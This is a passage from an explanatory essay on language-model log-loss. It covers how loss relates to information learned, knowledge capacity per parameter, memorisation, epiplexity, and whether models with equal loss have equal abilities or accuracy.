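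The objection hardly matters for short factual answers, since there are few ways to write "carbon dioxide". It matters most for open-ended writing and for agents working on long tasks that can be done in many ways. Patel and colleagues have not tested their metrics on either, and they don't know how quickly the signal would weaken with less competent experts.

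## Can loss measure how much a model has learned?

The measures described so far score a model's predictions at one moment. Researchers can also treat loss as a length in bits and use it to estimate how much information a model took in from its training text.

### Loss as code length

The tea sentence's loss of 22.6 bits is also roughly the length it can be compressed to if the receiver has the same model. Arithmetic coding achieves this by using about one bit for a token with probability 1/2 and about ten bits for a token with probability 1/1,000.

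But the receiver needs the model too. The parameters of a network like Chinchilla, at 16 bits each, take up 140 gigabytes. Much of that is not information from the training text, because the parameters start as random numbers that the receiver could generate independently. Prequential coding, which *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models* (2018) applied to deep networks, avoids sending the parameters at all:

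1. The sender and the receiver start with identical untrained networks.
2. The sender encodes the next token using the current network's probabilities, and the receiver decodes it with the same network.
3. Both train their networks on that token in exactly the same way, so the networks stay identical.
4. They repeat steps 2 and 3 until the end of the text.

The receiver ends up with both the text and a trained network. The length of the message is the total loss during the pass, with each token scored before the network trains on it. If the receiver had owned the trained network from the start, the message would have been shorter, and the difference is an estimate of the information in the network:

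information absorbed ≈ Σ (loss on token i when first seen − final model's loss on token i)

On a graph of loss against tokens, this is the area between the curve and a horizontal line at the curve's final loss. The table gives invented losses, in bits per token, for four texts of 5 million tokens. The vocabulary has 2,048 tokens, so an untrained network starts at about 11 bits.

| | Novels | Random letters, 16 equally likely | Random tokens, 2,048 equally likely | One sentence repeated |
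|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st million tokens | 8.0 | 4.2 | 11.0 | 0.3 |
| 2nd million | 6.0 | 4.0 | 11.0 | 0.0 |
| 3rd million | 5.0 | 4.0 | 11.0 | 0.0 |
| 4th million | 4.5 | 4.0 | 11.0 | 0.0 |
| 5th million | 4.2 | 4.0 | 11.0 | 0.0 |
| Final model | 4.0 | 4.0 | 11.0 | 0.0 |
| Area (million bits) | 7.7 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.3 |

The final loss is 4.0 on both the novels and the random letters, but the network absorbed almost 40 times as much information from the novels. To predict the letters as well as possible, it only had to learn that sixteen tokens occur equally often. It had nothing to learn from the random tokens, which have the highest loss, and very little to learn from the repeated sentence, which has the lowest.

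If the loss falls towards its floor as B/D^β, as in the Chinchilla formula, the area after D tokens is β/(1−β) × B × D^(1−β). For Chinchilla, this is about 80 billion nats, or 14 gigabytes, which is a tenth of the size of the parameters and about 3% of the message for the whole training text. Doubling the training text would increase the area by only 64%. *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (2025) also concludes that the information in a model grows more slowly than its training data.

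The estimate is rough because each of the two message lengths is only an upper limit on the shortest possible one, so their difference may be too high or too low. A stricter method, requential coding, trains a student network on text sampled from a teacher network. It counts only the bits needed to specify each sample to someone who already has the student. That number is approximately the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two networks' predictions. According to *Requential Coding* (2026), this method takes about 2.33 times the computation of ordinary training. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues found in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) that the simple area is typically several times larger than the strict estimate, though the two mostly rank data sets similarly.

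The area also depends on where training starts. *Measuring Information Transfer in Neural Networks* (2020) compares two networks that reached about the same loss on a set of images. One had already been trained on part of the task and needed far fewer examples, so its area was smaller, even though it had learned at least as much in total. The area therefore measures what a network learned during one run, and it can't be used to compare finished models whose training curves are unknown.

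### Bits of knowledge per parameter

The area combines everything a model learns, from spelling to history. To count facts alone, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained networks on biographies of invented people. Each person had a random name, gender, birth date, birth city, university, field of study and employer. Because the program drew these at random, the amount of information is known exactly: 47.6 bits per person, apart from the name. The knowledge a network has stored is then what a guesser with no knowledge would lose minus what the network loses:

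bits learned per person = (27.3 − loss on the name) + (47.6 − loss on the attributes)

The 27.3 bits come from the 160 million possible names. Even a perfect network can't predict which of the million people the next biography describes, so its loss on the name is still 19.9 bits. It has therefore learned 7.3 bits about which names exist and 47.6 bits of attributes, or 54.9 bits per person.

Allen-Zhu and Li sum both losses over only the tokens that carry facts, because a network can lower its average loss over whole sentences by learning stock phrases without learning anything about the person. They also prove that, apart from small terms, a network's parameters must take up at least this many bits for it to reach the same losses on randomly generated facts.

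They trained GPT-2-style networks with 1 million to 500 million parameters on facts about up to 10 million people. When each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, the best networks stored at least 2 bits per parameter, and none exceeded 2.3. When each fact appeared 100 times, the maximum was about 1 bit per parameter. Two newer architectures, LLaMA and Mistral, matched GPT-2 at 1,000 appearances, but at 100 appearances GPT-2 stored up to 1.3 times as much as they did. Rounding the trained parameters to 8 bits caused almost no loss of capacity, while rounding to 4 bits more than halved it.

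Allen-Zhu and Li calculate that a model with 7 billion parameters could store 14 billion bits of knowledge, more than English Wikipedia and textbooks contain combined. The comparison depends on their guess that those sources, with about 20 billion words, contain less than 0.7 bits of knowledge per word. The storage figure also assumes clean training data. When seven eighths of the training tokens were junk, networks stored one twentieth as much useful knowledge, even though each useful fact still appeared 100 times. Putting a special token in front of the useful text raised this to half as much as with clean data.

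### Memorised strings and memorised text

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured storage without any facts or language. They trained small GPT-2-type networks on strings of 64 tokens, each drawn at random from a vocabulary of 2,048. A string contains 64 × 11 = 704 bits, and the number of bits memorised is

704 × number of strings − total loss on those strings in bits

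Here the loss is measured on the training strings, after many passes over them. The loss on new strings can't fall below 11 bits per token however long training lasts, because the strings share no patterns to learn. Networks memorised small sets completely. With larger sets, the number of bits memorised levelled off, and Morris and colleagues took the highest value as the network's capacity. A network with 6.86 million parameters had a capacity of 25.1 million bits, or about 36,000 strings. Capacity averaged 3.5 bits per parameter when training used 16-bit numbers and 3.8 when it used 32-bit numbers.

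Longer training may explain part of the difference from the 2 bits in the biography experiments. Each run processed 2 billion strings, so a network with 36,000 strings to memorise would train on each one over 50,000 times. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) treats the two figures as a range of 2 to 4 bits per parameter. But *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports only 0.78 bits for transformers that had to memorise random labels. The number therefore depends on the task and the training procedure.

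With real text, a low loss on a training passage may come from memorising the passage or from knowing the language well. To separate the two, Morris and colleagues compare the network with a reference model trained on much more text:

unintended memorisation = reference model's loss on the passage − network's loss on it, or zero if this is negative

If a passage takes 300 bits to encode with the reference model and 180 with the network, the network counts as having memorised 120 bits of it. A model that can calculate gives the 31-digit value of 2^100 a high probability without having seen it. If the reference model can do this, the network's low loss on that answer doesn't count as memorisation. The reference model had trained on the same passages among many others, so this method would miss anything that both models had memorised.

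When Morris and colleagues trained networks on web text, the networks memorised individual passages until they reached capacity. With larger training sets, unintended memorisation fell, and the loss on held-out text began to improve. The researchers suggest that a network that can't store every passage separately has to rely on what the passages have in common. They also gave networks the first 32 tokens of a passage and checked whether the networks completed it correctly. When the training set was large and free of duplicates, the networks completed training passages about as often as passages they had never seen, so reproducing a text doesn't prove that a network memorised it.

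### Epiplexity

Finzi and colleagues wanted a measure of how much structure there is in data for a learner to find. Their starting point is a message in two parts, a program that assigns probabilities to the data and the data encoded with those probabilities. Among all programs P that run within a time limit T, they take the one that minimises

length of P in bits + expected log-loss of P on the data in bits

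The length of this program is the data's epiplexity, which measures structure in bits. The expected log-loss is called time-bounded entropy and is the number of bits that remain unpredictable.

The time limit matters because some data comes from a simple process that no practical learner could discover. A pseudorandom number generator is a short program, so its output contains little information for someone with unlimited computation. Cryptographers believe that no feasible computation can distinguish the output of a good generator from true randomness. For a learner with limited computation, this output has nearly maximal entropy and almost no epiplexity.

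Nobody can search through all programs, so Finzi and colleagues use neural networks. They vary the network's size and the amount of training data to find the combination that gives the shortest total message for a fixed amount of computation. They then estimate epiplexity from the area between that network's loss curve and its final loss, or with requential coding. A badly chosen learning rate can enlarge the area by slowing the fall in loss, even if the network learns no more. It also lengthens the total message, so choosing the shortest message helps to rule it out.

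The clearest example uses cellular automata. In a row of 64 cells, each on or off, a rule sets each cell's next state based on its current state and those of its two neighbours. The network is given a random starting row and has to predict the row after 48 steps. It quickly learned to do this under rule 15 and made no progress under rule 30. Under rule 54, the loss kept falling slowly, which gave by far the highest epiplexity. The three rules are equally short, so the length of the program that generates the data doesn't determine how much a learner can get from the data.

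They also trained networks on chess games written in two ways, with the final position either after the moves or before them. Both versions contain the same information, so a perfect predictor would have the same total loss on each. The networks had a higher loss when the position came first, because they had to work out which moves could have led to it, but the epiplexity was also higher. The network with the higher loss had learned more that was useful elsewhere, since after further training it solved chess puzzles about as well as the other network and was considerably more accurate at judging which side was ahead.

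Web text had the highest epiplexity, followed by chess games and then small images. Over 99% of the information in the images was unpredictable detail, such as exact pixel values. Finzi and colleagues suggest that this helps explain why training on text transfers to more tasks than training on images. They stress that epiplexity measures the amount of structure, not whether a particular task needs it.

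The evidence that higher epiplexity leads to better transfer is still limited. Su, Potapczynski and colleagues (2026), in *Epiplexity Guided Data Selection and Generation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, call the idea largely untested. They trained one model on each of five kinds of text and found a correlation of 0.88 between epiplexity and average accuracy on seven tasks, which is only borderline significant with five models (p = 0.05). They then chose training data to increase epiplexity as fast as possible. With 1.3 billion parameters, average accuracy was 43.3%, compared with 42.8% for the best existing method and 42.2% without selection. With 124 million parameters, the advantage over the existing method was 0.1 points, well within the variation between runs.

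*PRECOCIAL* (2026) uses small programs to generate artificial training data for language models. Programs whose data had higher epiplexity tended to produce models with lower perplexity on Wikipedia text after further training (a rank correlation of −0.64). The final loss on the artificial data was almost uncorrelated with that perplexity (−0.08). But epiplexity was less useful for choosing between similar programs. In two of three searches for better programs, the program kept after the fifth round had higher epiplexity than the final one, although the final one led to lower perplexity.

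### Facts that a model stores but cannot use

All these methods count information without checking whether the model can use it. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in an earlier part of *Physics of Language Models*, tested for this ability using biographies of 100,000 invented people. They trained a network on the biographies, then trained it further on questions about half of the people, such as "What is the birth city of Anya Briar Forger?" Finally, they asked it the same kinds of questions about the other half, whom it had encountered only in the biographies.

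| Biographies of each person in training | Accuracy on questions about the other half |
|---|---|
| One, sentences in the same order for everyone | 9.7% |
| One, sentences in a random order | 4.4% |
| One wording, in five random orders | 70% |
| Five wordings, sentences in the same order | 41% |
| Five wordings, sentences in random orders | 96.6% |

In the first case, the network predicted the first token of each attribute in the biographies with over 99% accuracy, and it learned to answer nearly every question about the first half. It still failed on questions about the second half. Using a network with 682 million parameters and showing it each biography 1,350 times didn't help. Most of the 9.7% came from birth dates, which always directly followed the name.

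To find out why, Allen-Zhu and Li trained simple classifiers to read the attributes from the network's internal state at different points in a biography. When the network had been trained on one biography per person, a classifier could identify the employer only about 2% of the time at earlier points, but nearly 100% of the time just before the employer appeared. The network had apparently linked the employer to the birth date, university and other details that came earlier, rather than to the name, which is all a question provides. When the network had been trained on five varied and shuffled biographies per person, the classifiers could identify nearly all attributes right after the name.

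Two networks can store nearly the same number of bits even though one can answer almost every question about the stored facts and the other almost none. When Allen-Zhu and Li repeated their capacity measurements with one fixed biography per person, they again found about 2 bits per parameter, only slightly less than with varied wording. But they note that facts learned from the fixed biographies are almost impossible to extract.

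The problem comes more from the text used for the measurement than from log-loss itself. The loss on an employer's name is close to zero at the end of a familiar biography, but it would be high after a question that gives only the person's name. Measuring the loss on answers in the format people will use would expose the failure.

Including questions in the original training also helps. When it included questions about half of the people, accuracy on the other half reached 86.6%, even though each person had only one biography. Varied biographies of some people also improved answers about others who had only one. Whether a model can use a fact therefore depends partly on how it learned other facts.

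*Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) finds a similar pattern with more demanding questions. Models trained on repeated statements of a fact often gave approximately correct answers, but they did worse than models trained on varied examples when they had to apply the fact, combine it with other facts, or reason about what would follow if it were different. Training on varied recall and paraphrase questions helped, even without worked applications.

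*LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) reports that ordinary pretrained models, too, use different parameters to produce the same fact in different task formats. A model may therefore produce a fact when completing a sentence but not when answering a question, so an estimate of how many facts it has stored should specify the test format.

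## Do models with equal loss have equal abilities?

In the biography experiments, two networks trained on different text could store nearly the same number of facts, even though only one could answer questions about them. But developers often want to compare models trained on the same text, for example to choose between two network designs. Small models score near chance on many tasks, so developers may have only the loss to compare. If equal loss means equal ability, the better design is the one that reaches a given loss with less computation.

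The definition of log-loss doesn't guarantee that models with equal loss have equal abilities, because two models can make different errors and still have the same average loss. The argument that they do therefore rests on measurements, and the most extensive ones compare a model's losses on several texts.

### Predicting one loss from another

Brandfonbrener, Anand and colleagues (2024), in *Loss-to-Loss Prediction*, found that a model's loss on its training text predicts its loss on other texts, including the answers to test questions. The relation is a shifted power law:

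loss on text y ≈ K × (loss on text x − E_x)^κ + E_y

Here K and κ are fitted numbers. E_x and E_y are the lowest losses that models trained on this corpus could reach on the two texts. They can be higher than the irreducible losses, because a model trained only on code would predict poetry badly no matter how large it was.

Suppose E_x is 1.8 nats, E_y is 2.5, K is 1.2 and κ is 0.9. A model with a loss of 2.8 on text x then has a loss of 3.70 on text y. If its loss on x falls to 2.3, its loss on y falls to 3.14.

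The formula follows if both losses approach their floors as powers of the computation C used in training. If the loss on x exceeds its floor by a × C^−α and the loss on y exceeds its floor by b × C^−β, we can solve the first expression for C and substitute it into the second, which gives κ = β/α. But models also differ in how they divide their computation between parameters and data. A large model trained on little text and a small one trained on a lot may have the same loss on x. Their losses on y could still differ, but experiments have found that they are usually the same.

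The fitted curves gave good predictions for models trained with 20 times as much computation as those used for the fit. A similar relation links the losses of models trained on different corpora with equal computation, even when one corpus is all code and another has none. Brandfonbrener and colleagues consider a developer who has trained many models on one corpus but only a few (eight in one test) on a new one. Predicting the new losses from the old ones can be more accurate than fitting a separate scaling law to the few new runs.

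All these models had the same architecture and training recipe, though. To find out whether different kinds of model with equal loss also have equal abilities, researchers have to change the architecture or recipe and see whether the curve moves.

### Changing one factor at a time

In *LLMs on the Line*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) used over 6,000 checkpoints to study how loss on one text translates into loss on another. They trained Llama transformers and Mamba models with up to about 420 million parameters, and added public models from other developers. They fitted a curve to the checkpoints for each combination of settings, up to several hundred per combination, then compared combinations that differed in one factor. If changing a factor leaves the points on the same curve, that factor doesn't affect how one loss translates into the other, although it may affect how much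 computation a model needs to reach a given point.

They measured losses on five collections of text and on the correct answers to ten sets of questions. The training data mattered most. Replacing one corpus with another moved the curve substantially, although removing duplicates from The Pile corpus made no visible difference. Replacing Llama with Mamba moved it only slightly. Changes in network depth and width, context length (1,024 to 3,076 tokens), learning rate, learning-rate schedule and weight decay had almost no effect. They tried only two weight decays, 0.033 and 0.1, and a later section covers a wider range. They also tried Adam, an older optimiser, but most of those runs failed to converge, so they provide little evidence about optimisers.

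The table compares Llama and Mamba after about 8 billion tokens of training on each of three corpora. FineWeb-Edu contains web pages selected for educational value, C4 contains more general web pages, and The Pile combines many kinds of sources. The last three columns show answer losses. All losses are apparently in nats per token.

| Training corpus | Network | Loss on FineWeb-Edu | Average loss on five texts | ARC-Easy | MMLU | Average of five tasks |
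|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | Mamba | 2.90 | 3.63 | 5.27 | 2.14 | 3.88 |
| FineWeb-Edu | Llama | 2.90 | 3.58 | 5.73 | 2.24 | 4.04 |
| C4 | Mamba | 3.31 | 3.61 | 6.34 | 5.04 | 4.75 |
| C4 | Llama | 3.29 | 3.58 | 6.25 | 5.33 | 4.78 |
| The Pile | Mamba | 3.32 | 3.41 | 6.07 | 4.51 | 4.70 |
| The Pile | Llama | 3.32 | 3.41 | 5.96 | 4.46 | 4.68 |

Equal loss doesn't imply equal ability when the training data differ. The Llama models trained on FineWeb-Edu and C4 have the same average loss on the five texts, 3.58 nats. On MMLU, the FineWeb-Edu model has an answer loss of 2.24 and the C4 model 5.33, so the FineWeb-Edu model gives a typical answer token about 22 times the probability. Some of this gap may come from familiarity with the form of exam questions and answers, which are probably more common in a corpus of educational pages. The models trained on The Pile have the lowest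 average loss on the five texts, but higher answer losses than those trained on FineWeb-Edu.

When trained on the same data, the two architectures are much closer. Their average answer losses differ by 0.02 to 0.16 nats in the table, and by at most 0.18 in a second set of slightly smaller models. The gaps on single tasks can be larger. On ARC-Easy, the Mamba model trained on FineWeb-Edu has an answer loss 0.46 nats lower than Llama's, although both have a loss of 2.90 on FineWeb-Edu text. The smaller pair has a similar gap of 0.36. Neither architecture is consistently ahead with the other two corpora, so the ARC-Easy gap may be due to an interaction between architecture and data, or to chance.

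Versions of *LLMs on the Line* differ on how much the tokenizer matters. An early version lists the tokenizer, along with the data, as a main influence and describes its effect as moderate. The abstract published by ICML, a machine-learning conference, lists the tokenizer among the factors that generally have limited impact. The later version measures loss per byte, which probably explains most of the change.

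Suppose two models both have losses of 0.6 nats per byte on web pages and 0.8 on test answers. The first model's tokens average 4.0 bytes on both kinds of text. The second has a larger vocabulary, and its tokens average 4.5 bytes on web pages but still 4.0 on the answers.

| | Web pages, per token | Answers, per token | Web pages, per byte | Answers, per byte |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 2.40 | 3.20 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
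| Second model | 2.70 | 3.20 | 0.6 | 0.8 |

When loss is measured per token, the second model seems to answer questions better than expected from its loss on web pages. Its point on the graph lies off the first model's curve only because its tokens are longer. The two points coincide when loss is measured per byte.

Even the early version's results suggested that some of the effect was an artefact. Two variants of the GPT-2 tokenizer, which differed mainly in whether they added markers at the beginning and end of a text, gave noticeably different curves. A third tokenizer with a slightly different vocabulary hardly changed the curve.

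### The perplexity–capability correspondence

Lourie and colleagues turn these findings into a working assumption for choosing network designs. Under their "perplexity–capability correspondence", models trained on the same data have the same capabilities if they have the same loss, regardless of size, architecture, tokenizer or hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate).

The claim that models with equal loss have equal abilities is weaker than the claim that loss lets us predict what a model can do. Lourie and colleagues cite earlier work in which as few as 39% of tasks improved in a regular way with scale. Models with equal loss could still perform equally well on the other 61%. If so, two designs would acquire an ability at the same loss, even if nobody could predict that loss, and the design that reached it with less compute would be the better choice.

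The paper cited in support, by Mayilvahanan and colleagues, doesn't quite establish this. It measures performance by answer loss, which can follow a regular trend even when models can't answer the questions. The Mamba models trained on FineWeb-Edu never rose above chance on ARC-Challenge and OpenBookQA, yet the shifted power law fitted their answer losses just as well. Two models that have equal answer losses and guess at random do have equal abilities, but they are a weak test of whether equal loss means equal ability.

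Lourie and colleagues therefore added a check when they compared two places to put normalisation layers. They plotted accuracy against pretraining loss on several tasks easy enough for small models, including ARC-Easy, and both designs followed the same trend. The largest models had 134 million parameters, so the check doesn't show whether the designs would also follow the same trend on hard mathematics at a much larger scale. They recommend repeating the check for every new design, since a few evaluations take far less compute than training. They also warn that changing the training data breaks the correspondence between loss and accuracy. They nonetheless conclude that loss "fully captures capability" when the data are fixed, which seems too strong for evidence from a few easy tasks.

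A larger experiment tested whether it matters how a model reached its loss. Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, studied what developers can do when they run out of new text. One option is to train on the same text several times. The other is to have a language model paraphrase each document, up to 16 times, as a set of questions, a table or a similar format. They describe the value of this extra text by modifying the Chinchilla formula:

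L = E + A/N^α + B/(D + η × D′)^β

D is the number of new tokens, D′ is the number of repeated or paraphrased tokens, and η is the fraction of a new token that each repeated or paraphrased token is worth. In experiments on models with 14 to 600 million parameters, η fell as D′ grew, so adding more repeated or paraphrased text eventually stopped helping. With 20 new tokens per parameter, paraphrasing could lower the loss more than repetition could for models below about 50 million parameters, while repetition could lower it more for models above about 190 million.

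The two methods thus differed in how far they could reduce the loss, but models with the same loss showed no visible difference in performance. Qin and colleagues plotted performance against bits per byte on held-out text. For tasks such as school mathematics and programming, where the models' accuracy was close to random, they plotted the average answer loss. For five easier sets of questions, they plotted mean accuracy. On both graphs, the models trained with repetition and those trained with paraphrases formed a single curve.

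I find the result for paraphrases the more informative of the two, since a model that has read each document rewritten as questions and answers could easily have been better at answering questions than we would predict from its loss on ordinary text. But all the extra text came from the same corpus, so this was a much smaller change than replacing C4 with FineWeb-Edu. The graphs also show the mean of five tasks across a wide range of model sizes. Qin and colleagues conclude that loss is a "sufficient statistic" for capability, meaning that once we know the loss, knowing the training method doesn't help us predict capability. A single curve for the mean is compatible with that, but it could also arise if one method did better on some tasks and worse on others.

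### Compression and benchmark scores

Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly*, found a surprisingly strong relation between loss and benchmark scores among public models, which are the ones most users compare. The results above suggest that loss should be a worse guide for these models, because their developers trained them on different and often secret data. Huang and colleagues measured how well the models compress text, in bits per character, which is the same as measuring their loss. The benchmarks covered knowledge and common sense, coding, and mathematics.

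The correlation with bits per character was −0.881 for HellaSwag, −0.951 for the quiz questions in TriviaQA and −0.890 for MMLU. It was between −0.9 and −1 for every coding benchmark. The choice of text made some difference, as it did for Thrush and colleagues. The MMLU correlation strengthened to −0.930 when Huang and colleagues used textbooks instead of recent web pages.

Models trained on different data thus fell close to a common line. One possible reason is that most developers in 2024 used broadly similar mixtures of web pages, books and code, which differed less from each other than C4 and FineWeb-Edu do. Another is that larger models tend to have both lower losses and higher scores, as with those of Thrush and colleagues.

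Even when loss correlates strongly with benchmark scores, models with equal loss can score differently. With a correlation of −0.890, loss accounts for 79% of the variance in MMLU scores, so a model's typical distance from the regression line is √(1 − 0.79), or 46%, of the scores' standard deviation. If that standard deviation is 15 points, models typically score about 7 points above or below the line. Loss therefore predicts scores accurately enough to tell a weak model from a strong one, but not to choose between two good ones.

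The linear relation that Huang and colleagues call a universal principle can't hold exactly everywhere, because accuracy can't rise above 100% and seldom falls far below chance. The ladder experiments described earlier gave an S-shaped curve for MMLU within one model family, where lowering the answer loss from 1.15 to 0.90 bits per byte raises accuracy by about 10 points and lowering it from 0.75 to 0.50 adds about 22. A straight line can fit well if most of the models lie on the steep middle part of the curve.

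*Is Compression Really Linear with Code Intelligence?* (2025) objects more specifically that earlier work treated code as just another kind of natural language. Code is unambiguous and has a strict grammar, and programmers express abstractions explicitly, as functions and classes. A relation found for ordinary prose may therefore not hold for code.

Patel and colleagues found a rank correlation of only 0.36 between loss on web pages and accuracy on hard problems for 18 reasoning models. This is the clearest sign that the relation between loss and ability has weakened. The models differed in both training data and post-training, so we can't tell how much each contributed to the decline. The strong correlations of 2024 are therefore a poor basis for ranking current reasoning models.

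### Equal loss and different transfer

The best-known evidence that models with equal loss can differ in ability comes from *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream* (Liu, Xie and colleagues, 2022). They wanted to compare models whose loss was equal and as low as possible. Nobody knows the lowest possible loss for real text, so they used artificial text for which they could calculate it. In one experiment, a program generated sentences from a randomly chosen grammar, and the lowest possible loss was 3.196 nats. The models were masked language models, which predict a hidden token from the words on both sides of it.

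After pretraining, the researchers tested whether the networks' internal states contained the grammatical structure of a sentence. They kept each network fixed and trained a linear classifier to predict the grammatical category of part of the sentence from those states. They did this for two networks and a table.

| | Pretraining loss | Accuracy, task A | Accuracy, task B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 3.204 | 89.9% | 49.2% |
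| Adversarial training | 3.206 | 83.1% | 42.3% |
| Table of exact probabilities | 3.196 | 71.2% | 39.7% |

The adversarial training added an objective meant to make the network less useful for such tasks without raising its loss. This lowered accuracy by about 7 points on both tasks, while the loss rose by only 0.002 nats. The table lists the true probability of every token in every context. No model can predict better than the table, but the classifier did worst with it because the grammatical categories are hard to extract from the probabilities alone.

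Less artificial differences in training also had an effect. When Liu and colleagues continued to train a network after its loss had stopped falling, its accuracy still improved. Larger networks scored 2.0 to 6.9 points higher than smaller ones with nearly the same loss, depending on the kind of text.

Liu and colleagues explain this by what researchers call implicit bias, a tendency of the training procedure to favour some solutions over others with the same loss. A large network can represent the same predictions with many different parameter settings. When it reaches one of them, training doesn't stop, because text is unpredictable and every batch of examples still pushes the parameters a little. The pushes are strongest in directions in which the loss curves sharply. Liu and colleagues prove that for plain stochastic gradient descent with a very small learning rate, the parameters slowly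 drift among the settings with minimal loss:

direction of drift = −¼ × gradient of Tr(H), taken along the set of minimal-loss settings

H is the Hessian, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives, which POLCA also uses. Its trace, Tr(H), adds up the curvature in all directions. Training therefore drifts towards parameter values around which the loss is flat.

Flatter networks did better in their experiments. On a third task, the ordinary and adversarial networks both had a loss of 3.20, but the ordinary network had a trace of 8.0 and an accuracy of 55.7%, while the adversarial network had a trace of 19.3 and an accuracy of 50.2%. The same argument explains the advantage of larger networks. A large network can imitate a small one by duplicating its parameters, so the large network's flattest solution is at least as flat as the small one's.

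Liu and colleagues use an artificial language of matching brackets to explain why a flat solution should be more useful. To find a hidden bracket, a network can count how many brackets of each kind remain, or it can in effect memorise the sentences using many random features. Both methods predict the hidden bracket perfectly. Random features need many large contributions that cancel each other, which makes the loss curve sharply, so counting is the flattest solution. Of the two methods, only counting helps with a new task, measuring how far an arbitrary string of brackets is from being balanced.

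The explanation is plausible, but the proof covers plain stochastic gradient descent, while Liu and colleagues trained the transformers with AdamW, an optimiser that adjusts the step size for each parameter. Outside the bracket language, the evidence that flatness improves transfer is correlational. They also acknowledge that getting close to the minimal loss on real text is hard at scale. By either estimate of that minimum, the loss of a network of Chinchilla's size is still well above it, so training real models doesn't yet involve a choice among perfect solutions.

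More importantly, Liu and colleagues test how well models do after further training, which isn't capability as defined here. Two models that give the same probability to every token in every context write the same text and choose the same answers, so no test that uses only their output can tell them apart. The table of exact probabilities would write flawless sentences in its artificial language, and its weakness appears only when someone trains a classifier on top of it. The tests therefore show that equal loss doesn't guarantee equal results after further training, which a later section takes up. They don't contradict the finding that models with the same data and loss give similar answers without further training.

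### Sparse, stacked and compressed models

Llama and Mamba are different architectures, but both use all their parameters for every token, and Mayilvahanan and colleagues trained both in the usual way. For designs that change how much a network can store relative to how much it can compute, it is more doubtful that equal loss means equal abilities.

In a sparse mixture-of-experts model, each layer contains many alternative blocks of parameters, called experts, and each token passes through only a few of them. Such a model can store far more than a dense model that does the same amount of computation per token. If its loss equals that of a larger dense model, it may be better at recalling facts but worse at tasks that need several steps of computation. The average loss could hide this difference. Suppose 10% of tokens depend on facts and 1% on reasoning, and the sparse model's loss is 0.05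 nats lower than the dense model's on the first group and 0.5 nats higher on the second. Each difference changes the average by 0.005 nats, in opposite directions, so the two models have equal loss.

The difference on the reasoning tokens matters much more for a long problem. A rise of 0.5 nats in loss multiplies the probability of the right token by 0.61, for example from 90% to 55%. If a solution has ten such steps and any mistake ruins it, the chance of success falls from 35% to about 0.2%. These numbers are invented, and we would need to test real sparse models on reasoning tasks to find out whether they have this weakness. But we can't rule it out from the loss, and a benchmark of short factual questions would favour the sparse model.

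Models with equal loss may differ in ability because of their architecture. Liu and colleagues cite a finding by Tay and others that narrow, deep transformers do better after further training than wide, shallow ones with the same pretraining loss. They also cite work in which ALBERT, which applies the same layer repeatedly, did better than the similar model BERT on unfamiliar examples of an artificial reasoning task. One explanation is that many reasoning problems require repeating a similar operation, which a looped network does by design. If few tokens in ordinary text need such reasoning, this advantage would barely lower the loss.

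Mayilvahanan and colleagues mention a related exception to their results. Saunshi and others trained networks by gradually adding layers initialised from those of a smaller network. In these stacked networks, the relation between perplexity and accuracy was markedly different. Unlike switching from Llama to Mamba, stacking changes the order in which a network acquires its parameters, and perhaps what it uses them for. Mayilvahanan and colleagues suspect that weight tying, which uses the same parameters to read and predict tokens, might also move the curve, but they did not test this.

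Developers often compress a finished model by rounding its parameters to fewer bits or removing some of them, so that it needs less memory and computation. They usually check the result by measuring perplexity. Rounding slightly raises some of the model's probabilities and lowers others, and these changes can largely cancel in the average. But where two options were almost tied, a small change is enough to switch the model's answer. Suppose a model answers 700 of 1,000 questions correctly. After compression, it gets 40 of those wrong and 40 others right. Accuracy is still 70%, and perplexity may have barely moved, but at least 8% of the answers have changed, so someone who had checked the original model's answers one by one would need to check them again.

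### How much the answer depends on the comparison

Most of these results are consistent once we consider what each comparison held fixed. The studies that found a common curve within one experiment each kept the source of the training text the same. Changing the source moves the curve even when size, architecture and tokenizer stay the same, as happened with the two Llama models with a loss of 3.58. The correlations that Huang and colleagues found across public models are only an apparent exception, because they describe a broad trend among models of very unequal quality, and two models with equal loss can differ by several points without contradicting that trend.

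The measure of success also matters. Answer loss is the most regular because it is the same kind of quantity as loss on ordinary text. Accuracy is less regular because, as in the example of the four gases, it also depends on the probabilities of the wrong options. Averaging over many questions and tasks removes much of this irregularity, so the most convincing single curves, including those of Qin and colleagues, are for averages. There is little reason to expect two models with equal loss to agree on individual questions.

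Models can fall on the same curve of loss against test scores and still differ in ways the tests don't detect. The tasks used to compare Mamba with Llama mostly have short questions, so they rarely require a model to retrieve a detail from far back in the text. Such a comparison would probably have missed the large gap between Hyena and the transformer on recall tokens. A developer who uses loss to choose a design should therefore add a few tests of whatever that design changes: recall for an alternative to attention, problems with many steps for a sparse model, and question-by-question agreement with the original for a compressed one.

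## Can a model have low loss and still answer wrongly?

Models with equal loss can differ in ability, and sometimes the model with the lower loss is less accurate. Log-loss depends on how much probability a model gives the right answer, while accuracy depends only on whether the right answer gets more probability than any other. A model can therefore improve on one measure while getting worse on the other.

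Take questions with two options. Suppose a model gives the option it chooses the same probability c every time, and chooses correctly on a share a of the questions. Its average answer loss is

loss = −a ln c − (1 − a) ln(1 − c)

A developer who chooses between two models by loss may pick the less accurate one. For example, a model that is 80% accurate and 80% confident in each answer has a loss of 0.50 nats, while one that is 85% accurate and 99% confident has a loss of 0.70. The second model's loss is only 0.01 nats on each right answer but 4.6 on each wrong one, so the 15% of answers it gets wrong account for nearly all of its loss.

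*Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (Veličković, Barbero and colleagues, 2026) uses this formula to calculate how much more accurate a model must become to make up for greater confidence. The table applies it to the first model.

| Confidence | Accuracy needed for a loss of 0.50 nats |
|---|---|
| 60% | Impossible |
| 70% | 83% |
| 80% | 80% |
| 90% | 82% |
| 99% | 89% |
| 99.9% | 93% |

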